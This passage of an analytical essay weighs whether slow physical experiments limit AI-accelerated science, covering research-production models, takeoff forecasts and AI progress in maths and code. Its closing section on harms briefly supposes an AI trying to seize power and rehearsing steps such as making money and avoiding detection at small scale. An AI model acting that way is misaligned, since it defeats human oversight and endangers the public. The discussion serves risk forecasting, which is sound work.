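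By the same formula, AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work to make a single project ten times faster. If a biologist's experiments take up more than about five weeks of each year and AI can't speed them up, it can't make the biologist's work ten times faster. Amodei's tenfold gain is still possible if AI runs ten times as many projects at once, but those projects would need more laboratories.

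### Reorganising the work

The usual reply is that the shares don't stay fixed, because once thinking takes few resources, people or AIs can do much more of it to avoid waiting. Duraisamy accepts that this could happen and calls his own analysis simplistic. Amodei expects it to happen over time.

A ten-year project might consist of three years of thinking and seven years of waiting for 14 half-year experiments, run one after another. If AI made the thinking almost instant, the project would still take seven years, a 1.4-fold speedup. If the AI's planning also made half the experiments unnecessary, the project would take three and a half years, a 2.9-fold speedup. A tenfold speedup would require eliminating 12 of the 14 experiments.

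Some fields have managed reductions of this size. Claude needed 30 designs per target to find protein binders, whereas early projects tested at least 10,000, and Swift corrected its simulator with 50 seconds of flight. But these savings came in designing one component or controller, and later drug trials in patients have not shrunk by a similar amount.

Robots might also speed up experiments. In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader estimated that human-like robots could make real-life experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. Robots could keep a laboratory running overnight, but they can't make human cells divide faster. Another reader doubted that anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it, since AI could put more intellectual labour into the problem than our whole civilisation has spent on any topic. That is a fair point about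 bottlenecks in general, but it isn't an estimate of how long a particular one will last.

Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people also have to learn by trial how to reorganise their work, as factory owners did with electricity. An AI company can reorganise its own research in weeks because it owns the computers and employs the researchers, but a hospital that wants to reorganise its wards has to find out whether the change harms patients.

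### Models that count experiments

Several economic models from 2025 and 2026 treat experiments as a separate input to AI research. They ask how far more researchers, or AI agents doing the same work, can make up for a shortage of experiments. A common way to write this is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *R* is the amount of research done, *L* is the supply of research labour and *E* is the computing power available for experiments, with today's levels all set to 1. The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra computing power gives 266 times as much research. If ρ is −1, it gives twice as much, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a share of one half. A forecast of explosive progress can therefore depend almost entirely on one number.

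In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic estimate the two could do so fairly easily, but in a second estimate, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, they could not. Ten years of data from four companies is too little to choose between the two estimates.

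GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, predicts human-level AI in 2034 under its median settings, according to the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's own earlier model counted only labour, not computing power for experiments. Adding that computing power delayed its predicted date for a superhuman coder by about a year. Other corrections, including one for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out, delayed it by another four years.

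In the group's model, automating more of the programming helps less and less once experiments are the bottleneck. Progress then depends on research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, which is sample efficiency applied to research. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling in the speed of research takes less time than the one before, and progress explodes. Otherwise, each doubling takes longer.

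Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as *AI 2027* assumed, ten doublings take about 19 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 13 years. The newer model's median ratio is 1.2 when only taste improves, though 38% of its simulations give a ratio below 1. Real progress would be faster, since companies also keep buying computers.

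The mid-2026 update added the delay between discovering a better way to train AI and training a model with it. The group began to simulate training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecast. One of its forecasters also gave a 25% chance that unforeseen steps, which must happen in sequence, will make the takeoff last at least six months. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers several such obstacles, including expensive experiments and the need to retrain models, and concludes that none is decisive. It suggests that progress in AI software could become about ten times faster once AI can do all the research.

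In all of these models, an experiment is a run on a computer. The models may be good guides to how soon AI will be able to improve itself, but none has an input for a crash test or a clinical trial. To forecast a superhuman drug developer from a superhuman AI researcher, a forecaster has to assume that skill at AI research transfers to drug development. Reed rejects that assumption because an AI in a data centre would have no drug trials to practise on.

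### Mathematics and code so far

If slow and expensive trials limit AI as much as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, AI should have advanced fastest where answers can be checked quickly and at little expense, and it has. Mathematics is the clearest case. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

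AI has also solved problems that mathematicians could not. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The following month, a five-page paper by Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

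Computers can check proofs quickly, so AlphaProof could practise on a hundred million proofs of its own. If each attempt had taken a week in a laboratory that could run 1,000 at a time, the same practice would have taken about 1,900 years.

Progress in programming has been almost as fast. In surveys at Anthropic, employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The AI Futures Project thinks these estimates are probably too high. A study by the evaluation organisation METR found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low.

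The group uses such figures to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If AI now made coding only 4% faster, it would take 44 months, so the forecast would move back by less than two years, provided the doubling continues.

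Fields that need physical experiments have a more mixed record.

| Field | Time to check one attempt | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds or minutes, with a proof checker | Solved famous open problems in late 2026 |
| Programming | Minutes, by running tests | Reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months |
| Robotics | Minutes | Share of benchmark tasks done reliably rose from 17% to 43% in 15 months |
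| Protein binders | Weeks | Tens of designs per target where early projects needed thousands |
| New medicines | Years | Usual success rate in phase II by 2024, from about ten drugs |

The order fits the speed limit well, but companies putting most of their effort into mathematics and code would produce much the same order. Reed points out that AI companies have converged on programming and AI research as their main targets.

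Companies spent heavily on self-driving cars for two decades, yet progress was slow, which is hard to blame on lack of effort. In forecasting, by contrast, general-purpose models are nearly as good as professional forecasters, even though it may take months to learn whether a prediction came true and AI companies did not make forecasting a main target. So an AI does not always need fast feedback in a field to become good at it, at least when the work is mostly reading and reasoning.

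The two explanations are also hard to separate because researchers put more effort into fields where trials are cheap. Reed quotes a researcher who says that AI researchers want a clear evaluation of progress that they can optimise for. Mathematics and code provide one immediately.

AI progress also depends on past effort. Duraisamy cites weather forecasting as a real success outside mathematics and code, and notes that this success followed more than 50 years of work on simulators and on methods for combining data from many sensors. He also cites a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AlphaFold did a billion years of PhD work in one year. Duraisamy estimates that producing the data it learned from took about 100,000 years of such work. If both figures are right, each year of laboratory work saved 10,000 years of later work. An experimental field can therefore advance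 very fast once people have run the trials.

It is too early to test Amodei's forecast. If his five to ten years began at the end of 2026, they would end between 2031 and 2036, and a drug that AI designs today may not finish its trials before then. Phase II trials will give an earlier sign. If AI has become better at choosing targets, its drugs should succeed in Phase II more often than the 40% in the 2024 count. Researchers would need results from about 50 drugs to tell a true success rate of 60% from one of 40%.

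The AI Futures Project has already checked its own forecast and finds that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also lists misses, such as its prediction that China would by now have merged its AI projects. Its record is good evidence that it understands progress in AI research, but the scenario has that progress spreading to other fields later, so that part of the forecast is still untested.

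### Forecasts of harm

A forecast of benefits has to allow for the slowest users, such as hospitals and courts. In her published exchange with Narayanan, Cotra says that a forecast of harm should focus instead on where the first explosive consequences will happen. She adds that regulation and people's preferences will not hold back illegitimate uses the way they hold back helpful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast leaves out military AI, which they say needs separate analysis.

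Some of the limits on speed don't apply to criminals, as Cotra argues. A self-driving company has to drive hundreds of millions of miles largely to show that its cars are safe, but a criminal doesn't have to prove safety to anyone. Other limits remain, because a criminal's materials and equipment obey the same physical laws as everyone else's. Which limits matter depends on the project.

Computer break-ins, fraud and mass manipulation need few or no physical trials. An attacker can make many attempts at little cost, quickly see which worked and try again, so these activities are closer to chess than to medicine. The AI Futures Project judged in mid-2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. Narayanan was less worried about computer security in 2025, arguing that defenders can also automate their search for weaknesses. He wanted regular contests between automated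 attackers and defenders to measure who was ahead.

Anyone building a physical weapon still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and find out whether it works. Better advice could prevent mistakes but would not speed up the physical steps. Secrecy makes trials harder, because a small group can't run a thousand tests in parallel without someone noticing. Narayanan therefore prefers to control physical bottlenecks, for example by screening orders for dangerous materials. He could support some kind of pause in AI development if a controlled experiment gave strong evidence that AI could guide novices through making a deadly virus, and if a pause would keep that ability from attackers.

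This protection is weaker against a state, which can afford laboratories and test sites. War also produces trial results that nobody could collect in peacetime. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and thinks those who hold such data have more power than they realise.

Cotra is most concerned about AI that becomes very general inside a company, through games, simulations and the company's own work, and then reaches the world with abilities that nobody has prepared for. Narayanan thinks this unlikely because he expects much of the learning to happen in public use. He agreed that his views would change substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems rapidly gaining authority over broad areas, such as purchasing decisions and large sums of money.

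An AI that tried to seize power might get only one serious attempt, since people would probably try to shut it down if it failed. Reed expects such an AI to do poorly, comparing it to his own plans for the board game Twilight Imperium. That may be right for an AI with no experience of the world, but AI systems already interact with hundreds of millions of people, and an AI could rehearse parts of a plan, such as making money or avoiding detection, at small scale.

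Cotra hopes that AI will need a lot of real-world data, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms and people would have many chances to learn from them. This helps only where defenders can learn at least as fast as attackers. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested in people, and even the exceptionally fast Covid-19 trial took more than three months while the virus kept spreading.
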